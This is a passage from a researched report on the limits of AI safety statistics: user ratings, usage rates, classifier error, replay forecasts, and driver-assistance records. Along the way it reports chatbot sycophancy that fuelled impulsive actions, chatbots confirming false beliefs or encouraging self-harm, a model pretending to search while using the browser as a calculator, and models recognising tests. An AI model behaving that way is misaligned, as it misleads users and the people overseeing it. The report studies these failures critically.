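The 71% figure was also for search answers, whereas the most troubling behaviour came in chat. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its "designed tone". The company suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. A few people had chatted for two hours. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot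 for social entertainment, and said a product like this could not be improved "solely in the lab".

Here the early users' unusual behaviour was useful, because people who chat for two hours to find a system's limits will discover failures that ordinary searches would not. But they can't show how common those failures will be. Microsoft told its testers that most of them wouldn't run into the problem because it took a lot of prompting. That may have been true of people using the chatbot as a search engine in the first week, but it was a less safe assumption about later users who came for company or entertainment.

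### The GPT-4o update

Two years later, OpenAI had a much clearer warning before a launch but followed the ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

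OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published just after the rollback, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the evidence available before the launch:

| Evidence | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
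| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" |

Testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI launched it because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this decision "the wrong call".

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. If the company assigns the versions at random, the two groups should contain similar people with similar rating habits, which removes much of the selection described above. The difference in approval between two versions is therefore more informative than either approval share alone. But the comparison still depends on what approval measures. If people like flattery, the more flattering model will get higher approval even in a fair test.

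Training made the problem worse because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which made highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The A/B test then judged the model partly on the same kind of ratings, so any tendency of users to reward flattery could both shape the model and help it pass the test. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and thought several other changes, including one to the model's memory of users, may have contributed. It published no approval figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version.

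The wider release did reveal the problem within three days. OpenAI was watching early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", though it did not say which of these was decisive. Its planned changes included blocking a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and adding a test phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. Volunteers may well describe problems that a thumbs-up does not show, but they are also more self-selected than users in an ordinary A/B test.

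### Conversations that users rated highly

The best evidence on whether users like potentially harmful conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave users "disempowered", meaning that they hold false beliefs about reality, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a plot against them has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

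The researchers started with 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds. In checks against human labels, the first step kept almost 90% of conversations with a moderate or severe problem, and over 95% of the second model's grades were within one level of the human grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grade of "moderate" counts as agreeing with a human grade of "severe".

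Anthropic reported severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. These are rates of risky conversations, not of confirmed harm.

Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a different dataset than the December sample. They ran the same classifiers on 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these interactions overall, and to a higher percentage of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion.

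The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened. Approval fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or taken on judgements that were not their own, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. This contrast is partly due to how the researchers identified the cases. The signs of a distorted action included regret, such as a user wishing they had not sent a message Claude had written, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased. The contrast still matters for safety, because people who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain.

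High ratings don't prove that users wanted to be misled. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the misleading part. The researchers also didn't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Some flagged conversations may also have been helpful.

The thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while flagged conversations, a sign of risk, also became more common in the same data. A developer who relied on approval ratings would have reported steady improvement.

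Sharma and colleagues could not determine why flagged conversations increased. Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people complained about them and other kinds of conversation took up a larger share of the ratings. By a rough calculation, this explains little of the increase, because even if the whole rise in approval came from complaints that disappeared, the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by only about 11%. The researchers describe a sharp increase around June 2025. They also found increases within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation. The people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

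Rated conversations look different from the rest. By November 2025, about 4% of them involved a user with moderate signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval in their life, compared with about 1.8% of the general sample a month later. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates between the two datasets, because people choose what to rate. That choice is a likely reason for the gap, though the different dates could account for some of it.

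Rare harm would also barely change an approval share. If one in a thousand rated conversations is severely harmful and every user in those conversations gives a thumbs-down, eliminating the harm would raise approval by at most 0.1 percentage points. With about 43,000 ratings a month, as in Anthropic's data, chance alone can move the share by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

### A survey of committed users

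Users rate single conversations, but some claims about safety rest on what long-term users say about their lives. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. According to the abstract, 3% reported that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation". The results section states more specifically that 30 people wrote, without being asked about it, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide.

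The researchers emailed people chosen at random from a list of Replika users. Respondents had to be students aged 18 or over who had used the app for more than a month. In late 2021, they completed a 40-to-60-minute survey and received a $20 gift card. Random invitations protect against the company picking its happiest customers, but they don't make the respondents representative, because people decide whether to answer and those who had given up on Replika within a month were not eligible.

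Suppose 10,000 students try a chatbot app and 2,000 still use it after a month. The app prevents a crisis for 3% of the 2,000 who stay, or 60 people, and makes 3% of the 8,000 who leave feel worse, or 240 people. A survey of the remaining users could find all 60 people the app helped but none of the 240 it made feel worse. In the worst case, someone the app failed could not answer because they had died.

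In the survey, one student described feeling dependent on Replika for their mental health, and two were uncomfortable with its sexual conversations. Of all respondents, 36.7% reported none of the positive outcomes the researchers were looking for. Since the 30 students raised suicide unprompted, the share of respondents with such an experience could be higher than 3%. Harms could also be more common than the survey recorded, because some students may not have mentioned them.

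Thirty people credited Replika with keeping them alive. That is a serious reason to study the app, but it does not establish that Replika reduces suicide, because there was no comparison with similar students who had not used it. Some of the 30 might have found help elsewhere. Replika also referred anyone who used certain words about suicide to crisis lines, so part of any benefit may have come from the referral rather than the companion. Maples and colleagues write that "selection bias in survey responses", along with possible contrary evidence, means the positive findings need further study before anyone concludes whether such apps work. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits for well-being.

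### What ratings are good for

A single thumbs-down can be useful even if the approval share is not. It identifies a particular conversation soon after it happened and costs the developer almost nothing to collect. OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style that its tests miss. Unhappy users may be over-represented, but this matters less for finding faults because the developer needs to read their conversations. Approval fell when Claude's users regretted their actions, which suggests that ratings can pick up some serious harms as well as bugs.

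Chatbot developers can find more failures by looking at what users write after a response. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect praise or frustration in the Google developers' messages. It found one or the other in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. When the model labelled a message negative, human readers agreed 85% of the time. This method covers many users who never click the rating buttons, but it still depends on users noticing that something is wrong.

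Automated judges cannot yet fully replace users. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict whether people had reacted well or badly to a chatbot's answers. All 26 predicted too many good reactions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate overall but identified only 61.5% of the conversations users had reacted badly to. DeepSeek V3 identified 11.6%. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the models missed bad reactions because most of them were to things like long-windedness or emotional insensitivity, which language models are less used to spotting than factual mistakes.

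## What can chatbot usage statistics say about harm?

Few users rate their conversations, so a developer can instead measure how often something goes wrong in its own traffic. Outsiders can't do this well. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no complete public counts of conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A search of an incident database found two matching reports for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

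Developers' figures suggest that troubling conversations are a tiny share of chatbot use but involve a large number of people. They are weak evidence that a model is getting safer, and they can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed the people counted.

### From a sample to a rate

The developer draws a random sample of conversations. A classifier, usually a language model following written definitions, labels each one. People label some of the same conversations to see how often the classifier is wrong. The developer then divides the number of cases by a total, such as all messages, all conversations or all users active in a week.

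The best-known results come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the last column uses 800 million to convert the percentages to counts.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
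|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one kind of sign. The signs are not diagnoses. OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed. It did not publish the sample size or the classifier's error rates with them.

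OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, a follow-up from February 2026, reported more than 900 million users and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new rates. If the old rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would have shown signs of suicidal planning.

In October 2026 OpenAI released statistics on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that the average was under 15 minutes a day and that less than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for over three hours straight. We can learn little from the average about the heaviest users, who are the ones people worry about, and 2% would be 20,000 of every million teenagers.

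### Messages, conversations or people

OpenAI's rate for psychosis or mania is seven times higher per user than per message. An invented example shows why. A million people each have five conversations a week, with eight messages in each. A thousand of them show signs of distress, each in two conversations and a total of ten messages. Signs of distress therefore appear in 0.1% of users, 0.04% of conversations and 0.025% of messages.

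| Denominator | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Conversations | 2,000 | 5 million | 1 in 2,500 |
| Messages | 10,000 | 40 million | 1 in 4,000 |

In general,

message rate = user rate × (flagged messages per affected user ÷ messages per user overall).

If everyone sent twice as many ordinary messages, the share of messages showing distress would roughly halve, even though the same thousand people were in distress. The share of users in distress is therefore a better guide to how many people need help.

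OpenAI's two suicide figures use different definitions as well as different denominators. The user figure, 0.15%, covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. The user figure would be higher under the wider definition.

The time period also matters. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total must be somewhere in between, and a weekly rate can't narrow that range.

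Similar rates from different companies may not be comparable. Sharma and colleagues reported severe potential for distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations, or 0.076%, which is close to OpenAI's 0.07%. But OpenAI counted people based on what they wrote, while Anthropic counted conversations, based largely on how the chatbot responded.

An average over all traffic also includes many conversations in which the harm is very unlikely. In Anthropic's data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Including the software conversations lowers the overall rate and makes a chatbot look safer than it is in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

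*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much the choice of denominator matters. It audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. A language model flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations for possible suicide risk or self-injury. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 cases, and in 77 of them Ash had offered crisis resources anyway. The remaining three are 3.75% of those 80 cases but 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, a 250-fold difference.

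The three failures are 3.75% of the confirmed cases, 0.38% of the flagged conversations and 0.015% of the whole sample. The paper's abstract reports the 0.38% figure. The 3.75% figure is the most relevant for judging how Ash responds to people at risk, although the 80 confirmed cases may have been unusually subtle, since the safety classifier had missed them all.

### When most flags are false

A classifier's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of other conversations it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. When true cases are rare, precision can be low even if the classifier makes few mistakes.

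Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations involve suicidal planning, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the flags are correct, and the measured rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. The size of the error follows from two of the classifier's properties:

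measured rate ÷ true rate = sensitivity ÷ precision.

False flags also distort trends. If the true rate halved, the measured rate would fall by only 8%, because almost all the false flags would remain. If the developer instead halved the false-positive rate, the measured rate would fall by 42% with no change in users' experiences.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of cases means tolerating some false positives. Without the classifier's sensitivity and precision, nobody outside the company can tell whether 0.07% is too high or too low. If the classifier misses more cases than it wrongly flags, the true figure is higher.

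The audit of Ash did publish these numbers. Clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicide risk or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55% and its measured rate was 1.8% instead of 1.0%. This precision is fairly good, partly because people bring such problems to a mental-health app more often than to a general chatbot. If the true rate were 0.1% and the error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of the judge's flags would be correct.

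Six cases are also so few that the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Ash offered crisis resources in all six, and from this Stamatis and colleagues calculate that it fails to do so in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so Ash could fail in about half of those and still be within this bound.

Many studies check only the conversations that the classifier flagged, which reveals false alarms but not missed cases. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostility in chats, rechecked 29 messages that its detectors had not flagged and found four that they should have. Classifiers can also make large errors on ordinary labels. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a classifier for messages in which users were "expressing" something had a sensitivity of 0.78 and a precision of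 0.35. By the formula above, it would report more than twice the true share of such messages.

The choice of detector can affect the measured rate of risky chatbot behaviour more than any plausible change in the model. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran four detectors on the same 10,066 chatbot responses, looking for eight kinds of risky behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging users to replace human relationships. The detectors flagged 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.2% and 3.8% of the responses, a ninefold range. The two lower figures may be swapped, because the paper gives 1.5% for a detector that should flag a response only if the 0.4% detector also flags it.

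### Why a falling rate need not mean a safer model

A change in the counting rule can by itself reduce the number of flagged conversations. In September 2025 the Ash audit counted a conversation if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs, and in December it required three. The count fell 61%, from 576 to 224 per 10,000 conversations. Under the December rule, September's rate would have been 258, so the fall was only 13% when both months were counted the same way, which is small enough to be due to chance. Stamatis and colleagues don't present the drop as an improvement, but a chart of the raw counts would have made it look like one.

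New users can lower a rate without reducing the number of people affected. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse. Suppose 100 million people joined the original 800 million and showed signs of suicidal planning half as often. The rate would fall from 0.15% to about 0.14%, but the number of people affected would rise from 1.2 million to 1.275 million.

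Distressed users may also leave. If a quarter of those 1.2 million moved to another chatbot, ChatGPT's rate would fall by about a quarter without making anyone safer. A blunt safety measure could cause this: Akpinar and colleagues warn that suppressing harmful content outright can drive people to less restrictive services. Other users may stay but become harder to detect. One Ash user made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the safety classifier did not flag messages written in it.

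Developers also leave some traffic out of their usage statistics. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and all Temporary Chats, which people can choose for privacy. They also excluded business accounts, outside developers' products and conversations with attached files. Someone with suicidal thoughts has reason to want privacy, so the excluded personal chats could well be riskier than the rest. If more people in distress changed their settings, the measured rate of risky chats would fall.

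Rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during a release. Whatever the cause, someone comparing one week before a new model's release with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the model.

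A better statistic for OpenAI's purposes is how often the model responds badly in sensitive conversations. New users who only want recipes don't dilute that rate. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for mental health and for suicide, and about 80% fewer for emotional reliance, than the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

OpenAI published only the relative reductions. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% of responses or from 40% to 14%, and those outcomes are very different for the people concerned. The standard for grading responses is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who applied it agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

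### Distress is not the same as harm

Some people who talk to chatbots would be suicidal anyway, so the share of users who express suicidal thoughts doesn't show whether a chatbot helps or harms them. Suppose this share is 0.15% for two chatbots. One might calm most of these users and persuade some to call a friend, while the other deepens their despair. A low share doesn't show that a chatbot is safe either, because people in distress may avoid one that treats them badly.

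Individual conversations show that both outcomes happen. In one of Ash's three failures, the chatbot gave no crisis resources, but the user wrote in feedback that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 19 chat logs from people who said they or a relative had suffered psychological harm. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. Because the researchers collected only cases that had gone badly, the logs can't show how common either response is.

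Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual distortion, which come closer to measuring harm. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as lower bounds because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so, and they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. As with Replika, judging whether a chatbot causes or relieves distress would require a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

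### Replaying old conversations on a new model

Developers can also use past traffic to test a model before release, for example by checking whether it does better in conversations that went wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 met its standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version.

This comparison has its own selection effect. OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models were handling poorly, according to an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that describes the model's safety testing. If two equally good models each failed independently in 10% of conversations, then on a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%. The real improvement may still be large, but the rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates it.

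Williams and colleagues avoid this by testing the new model on a random sample of recent conversations from ordinary traffic. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next response. A language model then grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team uses the resulting rates as forecasts. After release, they check the forecasts by grading real traffic in the same way.

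The developers make a good case for this method. Replays cover situations no test writer would have thought of, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Models are also less likely to recognise a replay as a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of real conversations.

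Replay's measured accuracy is mixed. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this is partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts.

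For GPT-5.4 the team committed to its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although after the model's release. On average they were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. The forecasts for the harms that OpenAI measured in October 2025 were also disappointing:

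| Undesired responses per 100,000 | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three rows, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the replay. A company relying on the replay would have expected encouragement of emotional reliance to fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its previous level.

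Replay also reflects the past user base, because every conversation comes from someone who was already using an earlier model. So far this seems to have mattered less than technical differences between the replay and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. But they tested successive versions of one product over a few months, and they warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in model capabilities.

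Forecasts are less accurate when they are based on older conversations. WildChat is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who accepted free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. The typical forecast based on WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. WildChat forecasts still identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, which makes the dataset useful to outside auditors who have no access to a company's logs.

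Replaying conversations is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, yet a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day.

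## What happens to a safety record when more ordinary users arrive?

A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for the mix of uses that produced it. As a product spreads, new users bring different tasks, and existing users may supervise it less closely. Either change can raise or lower the rate of harm even if the software stays the same.

### How much a clean record proves

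Suppose a system gets through *n* independent uses without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out. When *n* is large,

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 30,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, the Cadillacs that covered 1.7 million miles on Super Cruise without triggering a crash notification could have a true rate as high as one notification per 570,000 miles. Showing that a car's death rate is below one per 94 million miles, the national figure Tesla cited in 2016, would take about 280 million miles without a death.

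The uses must be independent, so a thousand attempts by one person at the same request count for much less than a thousand independent uses. The uses must also come from the mix that the claim is about. Safety engineers describe that mix with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of use and how often each occurs.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a manufacturer treat a component as "proven in use" only if the earlier conditions of use were the same as the intended ones, or close enough. If they differ, the manufacturer has to analyse and test the effect of the difference. The record of past use must also be for a specific configuration of the component, which is a hard requirement to meet for software that changes every few weeks.

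An invented example shows what a change of mix can do to the 30,000 clean uses:

| Kind of use | Uses in the record | Upper bound for this kind alone | Share of use before | Share after newcomers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 29,700 | 1 in 9,900 | 99% | 80% |
| Difficult | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 20% |

Suppose routine uses never fail and difficult ones fail once in 200. The system would still have a 22% chance of recording no failures before the newcomers arrived. If they raised the share of difficult uses from 1% to 20%, the overall failure rate would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000, ten times the original upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

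A cautious analyst can multiply the bound, 3 ÷ *n*, by the largest factor by which any kind of use has grown as a share of the total. Here that factor is 20, so the new bound is 1 in 500. If new users bring a kind of use that never occurred in the old record, there is no bound on the failure rate for that use.

### More city driving with Full Self-Driving

Tesla's drivers appear to be using FSD more on difficult roads. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from an investor's newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off motorways rose from 36% in the company's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Tesla's description of its method doesn't split miles by road type, so it doesn't confirm these shares.

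If the share of miles driven off motorways rose from 36% to 42%, the effect on the overall collision rate should have been modest. In November 2025 Tesla reported 5.11 million miles per major collision on all roads and about 8.9 million on motorways. With 36% of miles off motorways, those other roads must have had about one major collision per 2.9 million miles. At the same two rates, a 42% share gives 4.8 million miles per collision overall. The collision rate would therefore rise by 7% without any change in how safely FSD drove on either kind of road.

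The newsletter's crash counts, which come from reports to NHTSA on Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, rose much more than that. Crashes in which an airbag deployed rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 off motorways, and 160% to 536 on motorways. Their total was 2.7 times as high as the year before, so the crash rate rose only if mileage grew by a smaller factor.

Motorhead says that crashes grew faster than mileage, and that miles per collision also fell in Tesla's own reports. But it also says that Tesla now claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, up from eight times in February. That doesn't look like a worsening record, although a twelve-month average would be slow to show a recent decline in safety, and a change in the benchmark could hide one. The crash counts alone don't establish whether FSD's crash rate rose.

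### How drivers' attention changes in the first month

A driver-assistance record can also change because the same drivers start behaving differently. Researchers at IIHS and MIT followed people who borrowed cars with Level 2 systems for a month.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 drivers in the Boston area who used a Volvo S90 as their own car. Cameras recorded how often they were distracted on motorways by activities such as handling a phone, using the car's controls or eating. The drivers were in three groups that drove at different times, with software updates in between. The table shows the percentage of driving time they spent distracted, with and without Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system.

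| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

A trial that ended after two weeks would have found groups A and B about half as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it. In the second fortnight they were more distracted with it, but group A used it for only about an hour in that time, and group B for about 36 minutes. Group A's estimated odds of distraction were about three times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, but the 95% interval (0.96 to 11.2) just includes no change.

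Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers had newer software and training that emphasised the system's benefits. They also used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first fortnight, compared with 1.6 for group A and 2.4 for group B. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan says the researchers couldn't be sure that the software explained the differences. A later version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggests that heavy use on roads where the system works well may have led to distraction sooner. If so, distraction depends more on how many hours drivers have used the system than on how many weeks they have had it.

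*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) recorded 12,161 miles driven on Autopilot by 14 people in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None of them had used partial automation before. At the time, the car reminded drivers to put their hands on the wheel if it didn't sense them steering. If they didn't respond, the warnings escalated until the car slowed and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

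| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that did not escalate, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Drivers' hands already on the wheel when a reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Drivers were spending more time looking away from the road and doing other things, but if a company published only the lockouts, drivers would seem to have become far more attentive. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the warnings worked and responded before they escalated. The lockout figures also depend heavily on one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

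Neither study measured crashes, and a month is too short to show where drivers' attention eventually settles. But if attention does fade with use, a fast-growing fleet will look safer than a mature one. When a fleet doubles every month, half of its drivers at any time have had the system for less than a month. Once growth slows, that share shrinks, and the average driver becomes less attentive even if each new driver's attention fades at the same rate as before.

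### New people and new tasks on chatbots

ChatGPT's early users were mostly men, judging by their first names. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023, a few months after launch. Among users whose names were typically masculine or feminine, the feminine share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Young people are still over-represented, as users aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of all messages from adults.

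*How People Use ChatGPT* found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. People who had joined later sent only a slightly larger share of such messages, and most of the increase came from existing users. A developer that only compares new users with old ones could therefore miss a large change in what everyone is doing. On Bing Copilot, by contrast, newcomers accounted for most of the shift in tasks.

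The change in tasks probably matters more for safety than the change in users, since in Anthropic's data conversations about relationships were far riskier than those about software. In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of Claude rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. School holidays explain part of the fall in coursework, but a wave of new sign-ups also brought more casual users. If personal conversations were four times as risky as the rest, this shift alone would raise the overall rate of risky conversations by 10%.

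### Do users learn, or do the successful ones stay?

Experienced users seem to get more out of Claude. In a sample from one week in February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, type of use and country.

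If experienced users succeed more because they have learned, newcomers should catch up with practice. But if early adopters were better at using chatbots all along, average success will fall as the user base broadens and may not recover.

Anthropic says its adjustments rule out simple alternatives, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of task, but acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got poor results may have left. The adjustments can't rule out these explanations, because in data from a single week, a user's sign-up date determines how long they have been on Claude. Separating the two would require data from several dates, so that researchers could compare people who joined at different times but had been on Claude equally long.

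Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are still using Claude after six months, the remaining users will average 73% even if no one has improved.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured users' knowledge of the task rather than their time on the product. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Novices achieved verified success, for example by passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

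These figures measure success rather than safety, but they suggest that a record built by knowledgeable users would overstate how well novices will do. The true gap may be smaller because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make someone look like a novice.

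### Who supervises an agent more closely?

By one measure, new users of Claude Code supervise it more closely than experienced ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

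Anthropic attributes this to users coming to trust the agent and changing how they supervise it, from approving every step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

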